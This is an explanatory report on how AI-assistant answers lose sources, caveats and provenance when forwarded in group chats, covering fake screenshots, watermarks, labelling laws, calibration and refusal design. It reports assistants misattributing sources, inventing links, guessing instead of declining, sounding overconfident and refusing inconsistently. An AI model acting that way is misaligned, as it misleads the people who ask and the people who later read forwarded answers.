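The best-known wave of fakes involved Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Soon after they launched in the United States in May 2024, people shared screenshots of bizarre answers. In its *AI Overviews* statement, Google acknowledged that some were real but said they circulated alongside "a very large number of faked screenshots". Quartz quoted the company as complaining that some fakes were obviously silly while others implied it had returned dangerous results. Google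 had an interest in playing down its errors, and it did not publish a count.

Readers could not have told the real screenshots from the fakes by how absurd they were. One real answer recommended adding glue to pizza, a suggestion the system had taken from a Reddit post.

Repeating the question doesn't reliably show whether a screenshot is genuine either. The Birdwatch Archive (2023) contains a note by a user of X, formerly Twitter, who declared a ChatGPT conversation fake because the profile pictures looked edited and ChatGPT had produced different text when the user tried it. The pictures are evidence of a fake, but the different text is only weak evidence, because assistants can answer the same question differently each time. A failed attempt to reproduce an answer would rule out the assistant as its source only if the assistant's answers were very stable.

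Some of these pictures begin as jokes. Zaki and colleagues point out that a made-up post can circulate only as a screenshot, since there is no original to link or reply to. Its creator may expect friends to recognise the joke, but a reader several chats later lacks the context to do so.

Image generators have made convincing fakes easier to produce. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a test of such generators, includes a five-point scale for how strongly a picture suggests that a made-up conversation took place. AI models cannot be relied on to detect these fakes. In one example from *SynCred-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash was 95% confident that an AI-generated picture of a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was a real screenshot. The researchers chose this example to illustrate failure, so it does not show how often models make this mistake. Still, if a group member uploads a suspicious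 screenshot to an assistant and asks whether it is real, the reply is not proof.

### When the assistant names the wrong source

Assistants can attribute claims to the wrong source even when nobody has forged an answer. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answers separated fact from opinion.

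About 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common weakness, and 31% of answers had serious sourcing faults, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Another measure, accuracy, showed major problems in 20% of answers. Gemini did worst, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

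An answer can have a sourcing fault and still be true, so the 31% is not a rate of false claims. The broadcasters also have an interest in how assistants use their work. They asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which might have encouraged some false attributions. The team collected the answers in mid-2025, and the assistants have changed since then.

The sourcing errors matter more for later readers than for the person who asked. The person who asked could open the links and find that the cited page did not support the claim, but someone who receives the text in a group may see only "according to the BBC". In the WhatsApp experiment, these words made a false claim more believable and made people less inclined to ask about it, so a forwarded answer can mislead readers even if nobody intended to deceive them.

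In an earlier test, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked eight AI search tools to identify the sources of excerpts from news articles. The German broadcaster DW reports that they failed in 60% of cases. Perplexity failed least often, at 37%, and Grok most often, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 excerpts but signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times. Some tools also invented links. These rates do not apply to ordinary answers, because matching an excerpt to its publisher is harder than citing a page the tool has just retrieved.

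In February 2026, Full Fact's reporters began putting neutrally worded questions to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing a fact-check on the same claim. The models made multiple errors about where material came from. They placed footage in Iran or Israel when it was from elsewhere, accepted AI-generated political banners as real, and described a fake council poster as official. This was a difficult test, because fact-checkers had already found the claims worth investigating and many concerned breaking news. Its design differed from that of the EBU–BBC study, so it cannot show whether sourcing has improved since that study.

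### Marks that could travel with an answer

Developers could attach information about an answer's origin in several ways. The table shows whether each method would keep that information attached when the answer reaches a WhatsApp group.

| Mark | After pasting | In a screenshot | After WhatsApp compresses the picture | Can someone forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's name and the date, inside the text | Yes, if the sender selects that part | Yes, if it is in the picture | Yes, if the text is legible | Easily |
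| Sources named in words | Yes, if the sender selects that part | Yes, if they are in the picture | Yes, if the text is legible | Easily, but readers can look them up |
| Share link to the conversation | Yes, if the sender includes it | Only as text that nobody can tap | Only as legible text | Hard, if the page is on the developer's own site |
| Text watermark | Yes, in long passages with few edits | Yes, if software can read the text accurately | Yes, if the text is legible | Sometimes |
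| Signed image metadata | No | No | Usually not | Hard |

The assistant's name and the date are most likely to stay with a forwarded answer when they are part of the sentence that people want to share. A footer reading "Generated by AI" is easy to leave out, whereas "ChatGPT's answer on 5 December 2026 is that the polls close at 8 p.m." takes some rewriting to remove them. The date is useful because rules and medical advice change. But many users would find such sentences clumsy, and a sender who wants credit for the answer can still delete the name.

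When an assistant names its source in words instead of hiding a link behind a button, readers can look it up even from a screenshot. They can search for "the NHS page on ibuprofen for adults", for example. If the assistant cites the wrong page or misreports the right one, readers may trust the mistake because of the NHS's reputation. But a careful reader can discover the error by checking the page, which a vague attribution like "experts say" doesn't allow.

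A share link offers the best protection against fakes, because a forger cannot easily put an invented conversation on OpenAI's or Google's website. It also lets readers see the question. But readers have to open the link, its creator may later delete it, and it can expose private details. The page may not show custom instructions or stored memories that influenced the answer, so a staged conversation can still look spontaneous.

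### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in an assistant's choice of words that readers cannot see but software with the right key can detect. Google DeepMind described one such system, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024 and has used it in Gemini. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), describes a simpler method that makes the strengths and limits of watermarks easy to see.

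1. Before the model picks each token (word fragment), a secret rule based on the preceding text divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. The model gives green tokens a small advantage.
3. To test a text, the detector applies the same rule and counts the green tokens. Ordinary human writing should have about half.

If g of the T tokens are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

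The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds what chance would produce. A threshold of z = 4 gives a false alarm for roughly one human-written text in 30,000.

If 75% of an assistant's tokens are green, z equals √T/2 for a text of T tokens, and the detector needs 64 tokens, or about 50 English words, to reach the threshold of 4. A pasted paragraph would reach it, but "Ibuprofen is fine for back pain" would not. If each of that sentence's six words is one token and all six are green, z is only 2.4, and one in 64 human sentences of that length would score as high by chance. Under this rule, no text shorter than 16 tokens can reach the threshold. Translation and heavy rewriting also destroy the watermark, and factual answers are hard to mark because there are few other ways to write a drug's name or a date.

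Cutting a caveat from a long answer may leave the watermark intact. An answer of 100 tokens, 75 of them green, scores z = 5. If someone deletes the word "not", the score is still about 4.7, even if the deletion removes one green token and turns the next one red. The detector would correctly report that an assistant wrote almost all of the text, although the advice would now mean the opposite. Readers could easily mistake evidence of where the words came from for evidence that nobody has changed them.

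Somebody would also have to run the detector. Encryption prevents WhatsApp from running it on its servers. The app could run it on each phone, but it would need keys from every developer, and anyone who extracted a key could use it to forge or remove the mark.

Under the C2PA standard, which many technology and media companies support, software attaches a cryptographically signed record of an image's origin to the file. The signature covers a digital fingerprint of the image, so later changes are detectable. This suits pictures that an assistant generates and answers that it exports as images. But a screenshot is a new file without the record, and WhatsApp normally compresses photos into new files too. Sending the original as a document avoids the compression, though few people share pictures with their family that way.

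### Labelling duties in the EU and India

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. This duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. Systems already on the market received a few more months to comply. The companies must also make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

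These duties protect the person in the original chat better than later readers, who can't see a machine-readable mark without a detector. The Act also requires organisations to disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. But its rules for users of AI exclude personal, non-professional activity, so a man who pastes ChatGPT's view of an election into his family group has no duty to say that ChatGPT wrote it.

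India's amended information technology rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, require visible labels on synthetic content, plus permanent metadata or another identifier where technically feasible. Platforms may not let people remove these labels or identifiers. The rules define synthetic content as audio, images or video that seem real, so they do not cover an assistant's written answer pasted as text. It is less clear whether they cover a fabricated screenshot of a chat, since the definition is mainly about pictures of people and events.

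Both laws place most of their duties on companies, but the attribution usually disappears when a private person copies the answer. A law that covered private copying would be hard to enforce in an encrypted chat, and few people would want the monitoring it would require.

### Do visible names help forgers?

The main objection to naming sources in answers is that forgers can name them too. The WhatsApp experiment supports this objection, since the BBC's name helped false messages at least as much as true ones. If assistants routinely wrote "according to the NHS", readers would get used to seeing health advice in that form, and a forged answer would look normal.

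Forgers can type "NHS" whether or not assistants do, so removing names from genuine answers would make those answers less informative without changing the forged ones. The objection to naming sources is therefore stronger for names that readers can only recognise, such as a logo or "doctors say", than for references they can check.

A checkable source name helps least in small private groups, where much health advice probably circulates. If each reader has an independent 3% chance of looking up a named source, the chance that at least one does so is 95% in a group with 100 readers (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) and 14% in a family group with five. Anyone who finds an error must also tell the others, and the BBC's name made participants more inclined to stay silent.

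In the news experiments, naming the assistant usually lowered belief a little, so someone who wants to spread a false cure would do better to name a hospital than ChatGPT. The assistant's name is more useful to people who want to embarrass its developer, as the fake AI Overviews did, or to claim that a neutral machine has confirmed a political rumour. In those cases, a share link is more useful to readers than a name in the text, because if the link is missing they have a reason to ask for it.

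## How to state uncertainty so that it survives forwarding

An assistant can say that it is only fairly sure of an answer, but whoever copies the answer can leave those words out. The group then reads a more confident answer than the person who asked did. Careful wording can reduce this loss by making the doubt impossible to cut without damaging the claim. The evidence comes from experiments on how people read an assistant's hedges (words that soften a claim, such as "probably") and how they retell uncertain information. None of these experiments followed a hedged chatbot answer through real group chats.

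### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between the confidence a source expresses and how often it is right. If an assistant says it is 70% sure of each of 100 answers and 70 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level.

The table shows 300 answers from an invented assistant. People forward the answers without their expressions of doubt, and later readers take every answer to be 95% certain.

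| Answers | Confidence the asker sees | Confidence later readers see | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 100 | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

For the people who asked, confidence matches accuracy in every row. Later readers see 300 answers at 95% confidence, but only 215 (72%) are right. They also can't tell which answers were nearly certain and which were about as likely to be wrong as right.

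The Brier score measures both problems. For one claim, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true. If the assistant states it at 70%, the expected score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

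If cropping makes the claim read as 95% certain, the expected score is

0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.27

The answer is therefore calibrated for the asker but not for later readers. By this measure, later readers do slightly worse than if they had said 50%.

If a claim has probability p and readers take it to have probability q, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the uncertainty in the claim itself, which a hedge cannot remove. The second term is the penalty for reading the claim with the wrong confidence, and it increases when someone crops out the hedge before forwarding the answer.

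### How often assistants are wrong

How much doubt an assistant should express depends on how often it is wrong. *All evaluations*, a results page from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which models may decline to answer. The firm defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of questions on which it guessed, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

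In autumn 2026, the rate varied widely among leading models. The firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its late October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model can have a low rate and low accuracy if it declines to answer nearly everything. In an earlier set of results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Among models with the same accuracy, though, the rate strongly affects how many of their answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 67 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on half of the other 33 and the second guesses on 11% of them, about 20% of the first model's answers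 are wrong, compared with about 5% of the second's. The test uses hard questions, so everyday error rates should be lower.

*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes NOHARM, a study that compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with a benchmark from 29 doctors. The advice had the potential to cause severe harm in 8.9% of cases for the best model, GPT 5.5, and 24.5% for the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. These figures describe harm that could occur if patients followed the advice, not actual injuries, and OpenAI has released newer models since. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports another test, in which a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic".

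People who use an assistant can also do worse than the assistant alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three models, and a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

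| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming conditions than the people using the models, and about as good at choosing what to do. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often did not include it in their final answer. In one extreme case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

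The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the result is still a reason to be careful with messages that people write from memory after talking to an assistant, because they can be wrong even if the assistant was right.

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, had experts grade chatbots' answers to election questions and reported in February 2024 that about half were inaccurate. Those chatbots are now old, but the more recent EBU–BBC study also found frequent problems in answers about the news.

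### Why assistants often sound too sure

A language model's internal probabilities are a better guide to its reliability than the confidence it expresses in its answers. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can see how strongly it favours each option in a multiple-choice question. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) reports that these probabilities were the best calibrated of four signals, followed by how often the model repeated an answer over several tries, then verbal hedges, and finally confidence stated as a number. Calibration was better in English than in the other six languages, which included Hindi, so many WhatsApp users may get a less reliable signal than English speakers do.

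Training is one likely reason that assistants express too little uncertainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the human ratings used to train models were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. When they asked models to state their confidence, on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong. That error rate is out of date, but companies still have a reason to please users who dislike hedging.

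A worried person may get even less information about risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. An anxious parent asking about a child's high fever meets both conditions.

### How readers interpret an assistant's doubts

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's doubt reaches readers. Across several experiments, 301 people read a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but the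 estimates of people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers were also generally overconfident.

The team then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the readers' own answers did not become more accurate, probably because most readers lacked the knowledge to find a better answer.

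Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence without helping them spot errors, so a long forwarded answer may seem more reliable than it is. Cropping an answer could raise readers' confidence by removing the hedge, but also lower it by shortening the text.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles receiving a forwarded screenshot. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta. The team showed 5,151 US adults a picture of someone else's chatbot conversation about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and most pictures included some sign of the assistant's confidence or sources.

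On a five-point scale, readers rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made a similarly small difference, with right answers rated 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. A wrong confidence mark can therefore cancel what little ability readers have to notice an error.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what "85%" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the assistant had already checked its answer. Percentages earned less initial trust than "high" and "low" labels. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 52% said they check an assistant's answers partly to make sure they are accurate before sharing them. Checking gives the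 first sender a chance to catch a mistake, although people may check less often than they say.

More detail about doubt does not always make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some saw no signs of doubt, while others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step in the reasoning or for each word. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67%. People clicked a link for 32% of answers when each step had a score, compared with 56% when there were no scores, perhaps because they felt the checking had already been done. None of the displays made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

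Villavicencio and colleagues modelled their experiment on an earlier one that had a more encouraging result. It tested 404 people on similar questions, again with an AI that was wrong half the time. When some of the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people's accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The first-person wording also made people less inclined to use the system.

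Phrases like "I'm not sure, but it seems that" work less well once the text leaves the original chat. A group member who pastes "I'm not sure, but it seems that you can take both tablets" appears to be expressing their own doubt. If the next person deletes the opening words, "you can take both tablets" remains as a complete sentence with no sign of doubt.

Hedges also mean different things in different languages. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, native speakers gave the lowest and highest confidence they thought each expression conveyed. Their ranges averaged between 22 and 29 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful expressions than speakers of the other five languages did, while Japanese speakers read less into the confident ones. Each language had only seven to ten raters and its own set of expressions, so the exact differences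 are uncertain. But even a correctly translated "possibly" may convey a different level of confidence.

### What disappears when people retell an answer

People who copy an answer choose where to cut it, but the words they keep are exact. When people retell an answer from memory, they can drop a hedge from anywhere in the sentence.

In *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026) had people listen to economic forecasts and pass them on in voice messages. In the retellings, information about a forecast's reliability decayed more than twice as much as the forecast itself. As a result, reliable and unreliable forecasts influenced later listeners to a similar degree.

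Reliability came to mind less often while the speakers were talking, though they did not think it was less important or harder to explain. *Lost in Transmission*, an earlier version of the work, found that targeted reminders could overcome the loss. An assistant could include such a reminder by ending an answer with "If you pass this on, mention kidney disease." The next person might cut that line, but it would still have reminded the first sender if they had read it.

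Other retelling experiments used longer chains. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) followed conversations about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical. In its example chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second person and three reached the end. Management Issues' *Heard it through the grapevine* describes an experiment with a rumour about worm meat in a restaurant's food. The first people knew that the source was very unsure, but this doubt disappeared along the chain and later participants treated the rumour as fact.

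AI models also tend to lose hedges when they retell a text. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news story through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling the model each time to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 calls. Names and places lasted, while hedges, quotations and percentages tended to disappear. When the original texts varied in how certain they sounded, both the very doubtful and the very confident ones moved towards moderate confidence.

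An answer forwarded in a family group is unlikely to go through a hundred AI rewrites in a row, but it could plausibly go through one. For example, WhatsApp's message summaries could shorten it, and an explicit condition such as "people with kidney disease" may be more likely to remain in the summary than "probably". The experiment makes this a reasonable guess, but did not test it.

### Five ways to word the same answer

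The table gives five versions of an answer about ibuprofen and one about an imaginary election. The percentages are invented.

| Form of the doubt | Health answer | Election answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat at the end | "Ibuprofen is fine for back pain. Some people should avoid it, so ask a pharmacist." | "Polling stations close at 8 p.m. Hours can vary, so check with the election office." |
| Caveat in the same clause | "Ibuprofen is probably fine for your father's back pain." | "Polling stations probably close at 8 p.m." |
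| Number | "There is about a 70% chance that ibuprofen is safe for your father." | "There is about a 90% chance that your polling station closes at 8 p.m." |
| Named exception | "Adults who don't have kidney disease or take blood thinners can usually take ibuprofen for back pain for a few days." | "Polling stations outside the island districts close at 8 p.m." |
| Date of validity | "According to guidance checked on 5 December 2026, ibuprofen suits many adults with back pain." | "On the timetable published on 1 December 2026, polling stations close at 8 p.m. on 10 December." |

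A caveat at the end of an answer is the easiest to lose, because the first sentence makes sense without it. This is an inference from how people crop text, and no experiment has measured how often it happens. General caveats also help little even when they are forwarded. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the right and wrong drug doses both came with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional, so the advice couldn't help readers tell which dose was right.

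A caveat in the same clause as the claim stays with it when someone copies the whole sentence or takes a screenshot. There is good evidence that readers respond to such wording, since the openings that Steyvers and colleagues tested changed people's confidence. But people can easily forget a single word like "probably" when they retell the answer, and the word doesn't tell readers whether the doubt applies to them.

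A number is more precise than "probably" and may be easier to translate, though the point about translation is an inference from the differences between languages. The evidence against numbers is more direct. Models state numerical confidence badly, and readers disagree about what it means. A number may also be wrong for the next reader, because a 70% chance for one man's father may not apply to a neighbour with different illnesses. Numbers are safer when they come from a named medical source, such as the share of patients who had a side effect, than when an assistant estimates its own confidence.

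Unlike the other forms, a named exception can reduce the uncertainty itself. Suppose ibuprofen is safe for 70 of 100 readers, and 28 of the other 30 have one of the two conditions named in the sentence. Those 28 can see that the sentence is not about them, so it applies to the remaining 72 readers and is right for 70 of them, or 97%. If those 72 readers take it as 95% certain, the expected Brier score is about 0.03, compared with 0.27 for the unqualified claim.

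Naming exceptions works only when the assistant knows what the uncertainty depends on. If doctors disagree about whether a treatment works at all, there is no group of readers to exclude, and the assistant has to say that the evidence is weak. No one has tested whether named exceptions survive forwarding better than hedges. The best support for this is the AI relay experiment, in which concrete details outlasted hedges.

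A date is most useful in answers about elections, which can be right in November and wrong in December. It lets a later reader see that the information may have expired, even in a screenshot. It does not stop deliberate editing, as the lockdown rumour on LINE showed. A date matters less in answers about ibuprofen, because the main risk comes from the reader's own condition.

A sentence can also combine these forms. "On the timetable published on 1 December 2026, polling stations outside the island districts close at 8 p.m. on 10 December" contains a date and an exception, and is still short enough for a screenshot. Adding a percentage and a warning about official sources would make it more cautious, but people would be more tempted to shorten it.

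### Would hedging make answers useless?

Hedging every answer equally is less useful than stating the right confidence for each one, but better than expressing no doubt at all. In the first table, 72% of the 300 answers were right. An assistant that said "72%" every time would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its average Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.20, compared with 0.17 if it stated the right confidence for each answer. Removing all the doubt would give 0.26.

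An assistant should state well-established facts plainly. It can say "garlic does not cure COVID-19" without adding "probably", and readers then have more reason to take notice when it does express doubt.

A second objection is that readers ignore hedges. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not it expressed certainty. Collins (2019) found that when human speakers used phrases such as "I might be wrong, but I think", the phrases did little to change how claims affected listeners' beliefs. The evidence against this objection is that wording clearly affected confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and that "I'm not sure, but" improved accuracy.

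The methods explain part of this disagreement. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants 40 answers with different wordings, which makes a hedge easy to notice, and asked them directly for the probability that an answer was right. Warren and colleagues showed each person one conversation and found much smaller effects. A later reader in a group chat also sees one answer, usually without being asked to judge it, so the smaller effects are probably the better guide. That is a reason to name exceptions, because a reader with kidney disease then has a reason to stop even if the sentence's general tone has no effect.

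Confident rumours might also spread further than cautious answers. If an assistant says that a treatment "may help some people" and a rumour says that it "cures everyone in two days", the rumour is easier to remember and more exciting to share. Warren and colleagues found that wrong answers reduced trust more when they were marked as high confidence than when they were marked as low confidence, but the researchers had told people the truth. In a group where nobody corrects a confident error, people may never lose trust in its source.

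Cautious messages can still spread, as the milder list of pandemic precautions did on LINE. An assistant that exaggerated its confidence to compete with rumours would add more false certainty to the same chats. Assistants can compete better by putting the firmest useful fact first, such as "People with kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen," which is short, confident and safe to forward alone.

### Scoring each sentence alone

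Most tests of assistants grade the whole answer. For forwarding, developers could also test whether each sentence is accurate and suitably cautious when someone reads it without the rest:

1. Collect common questions about health and elections, and have experts write down the facts and the main exceptions.
2. Get an answer from the assistant and split it into sentences.
3. Show each sentence to people who haven't seen the question or the rest of the answer. Ask what it claims, whom it applies to and how likely it is to be true.
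4. Have experts estimate how many of the readers it covers would find it correct for them.
5. Calculate the expected Brier score for each sentence, and report the worst score as well as the average.

The next table applies this to three sentences, using the earlier assumptions about ibuprofen and invented figures for readers' confidence.

| Sentence read alone | Confidence readers take from it | Readers it covers | Share for whom it is right | Expected score |
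|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen is fine for back pain." | 95% | 100 of 100 | 70% | 0.27 |
| "Ibuprofen is probably fine for back pain." | 75% | 100 of 100 | 70% | 0.21 |
| "Adults who don't have kidney disease or take blood thinners can usually take ibuprofen for back pain." | 90% | 72 of 100 | 97% | 0.03 |

The coverage column is necessary because an assistant could otherwise score very well with sentences that apply to almost nobody, such as "Perfectly healthy adults can take ibuprofen if their doctor recommends it."

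Software could help check how answers express uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) provides a large set of hedges with human ratings. Terranova and colleagues built a tool that estimates how confident a phrase will sound by comparing it with phrases that people have rated. Its estimates were off by an average of 7.5 percentage points. *Green Shielding* (2026) includes instructions for an AI grader to check whether a medical answer explicitly says the diagnosis is uncertain because information is missing. Developers could run a similar check on single sentences.

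AI graders should not replace human readers. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with AI models simulating the participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted where real people would fail.

The evaluation has other weaknesses. It treats every sentence as equally likely to be forwarded, although people probably forward recommendations more often than explanations. Developers could give more weight to the sentences that users copy most, but they can see only some of the copying. The share of readers for whom a sentence is right also depends on the group. Advice on ibuprofen suits more people in a student football team than in a support group for kidney patients.

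The Brier score also does not reflect how serious a mistake is. A wrong closing time for a library and a wrong dose of a heart drug can get the same score, so health tests would need a separate measure of possible harm. A sentence can also score well even if the whole answer leaves out a vital warning, so this test should supplement the grading of whole answers.

Developers might also train assistants to score well by filling every sentence with conditions. Such sentences would be tiring to read, and people would be more likely to paraphrase them, which is how reliability information is most easily lost. To check for this, a second stage could ask volunteers to read the whole answer and forward it in their own words, then ask new readers to judge the version they received. If a long sentence did well in the first stage but arrived as "ibuprofen is fine", the developer would know to shorten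 it.

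## When to refuse health and political questions

An assistant could refuse to answer all or part of a question about a medicine or an election if the answer might reach thousands of strangers without its caveats. The main developers have been refusing less since 2024, but Brazil has forbidden assistants to recommend candidates, even to voters who ask. Forwarding strengthens the case for refusing some questions, but less than one might expect, because people who get no answer may act on a rumour instead. Nearly all the evidence concerns chatbot answers that researchers collected themselves or that people posted in public, not answers forwarded in encrypted groups.

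### Four ways to decline

The replies in this table are invented. The health question is how much ibuprofen the asker's father can take, and the political one is who the best candidate for president is.

| Type of reply | Health | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | "I can't help with that." | "I can't discuss elections." |
| Redirection | "I can't advise on his dose. A pharmacist can." | "I don't recommend candidates. The electoral court publishes their programmes." |
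| Partial refusal | "I can't say what dose suits him, but people with kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen." | "I can't choose for you, but here is how the candidates differ on health care." |
| Answer limited to safe content | "People with kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen." | "The candidates differ mainly on taxes and policing." |

Cropping does the most damage to a partial refusal because, without the opening clause, the rest looks like a complete answer to the question above it. A full refusal has no answer to crop, but people who see a screenshot of one may think the developer is hiding something. If an assistant gives only the safe part of an answer without saying so, even the person who asked may not realise that anything is missing.

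### How OpenAI trains models to decline

OpenAI used to train its models to either answer or refuse each request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why the company changed this. They asked o3, an older model, for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material in two wordings. It answered the dry, technical version in full but refused the blunter one. The model judged the apparent intention behind the question, although the information was equally dangerous either way.

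The newer method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the next stage of training, it receives a reward for each reply:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. For example, a complete but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal that offers good alternatives, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as the rules allow.

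Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe as the other on harmless and malicious ones. The prompts covered subjects such as crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data, but not elections, so the results provide little evidence about political refusals.

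Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer. An answer that is safe for someone who has described their illnesses can therefore earn full marks even if it would be dangerous for a neighbour who reads it without the prompt. Developers could also score how safe the answer is on its own, like the sentence test in the previous section.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) is another attempt to make refusals more useful. It adjusts a model while the model is running so that refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests are refused.

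### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom" and set out to list every reason its models should refuse. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a line from that version: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". In a later version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and ruled out using its models for manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes.

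OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the guidance on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Forwarding is foreseeable, and a later reader who follows forwarded advice is clearly affected. But the new guidance on context is about using conversations and memories to work out what people want, which helps the person asking more than a later reader the model has no information about.

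Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new spec with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI still wants its models to warn people about bad decisions and then let them decide, which fits poorly with refusing a question for the reader's own good.

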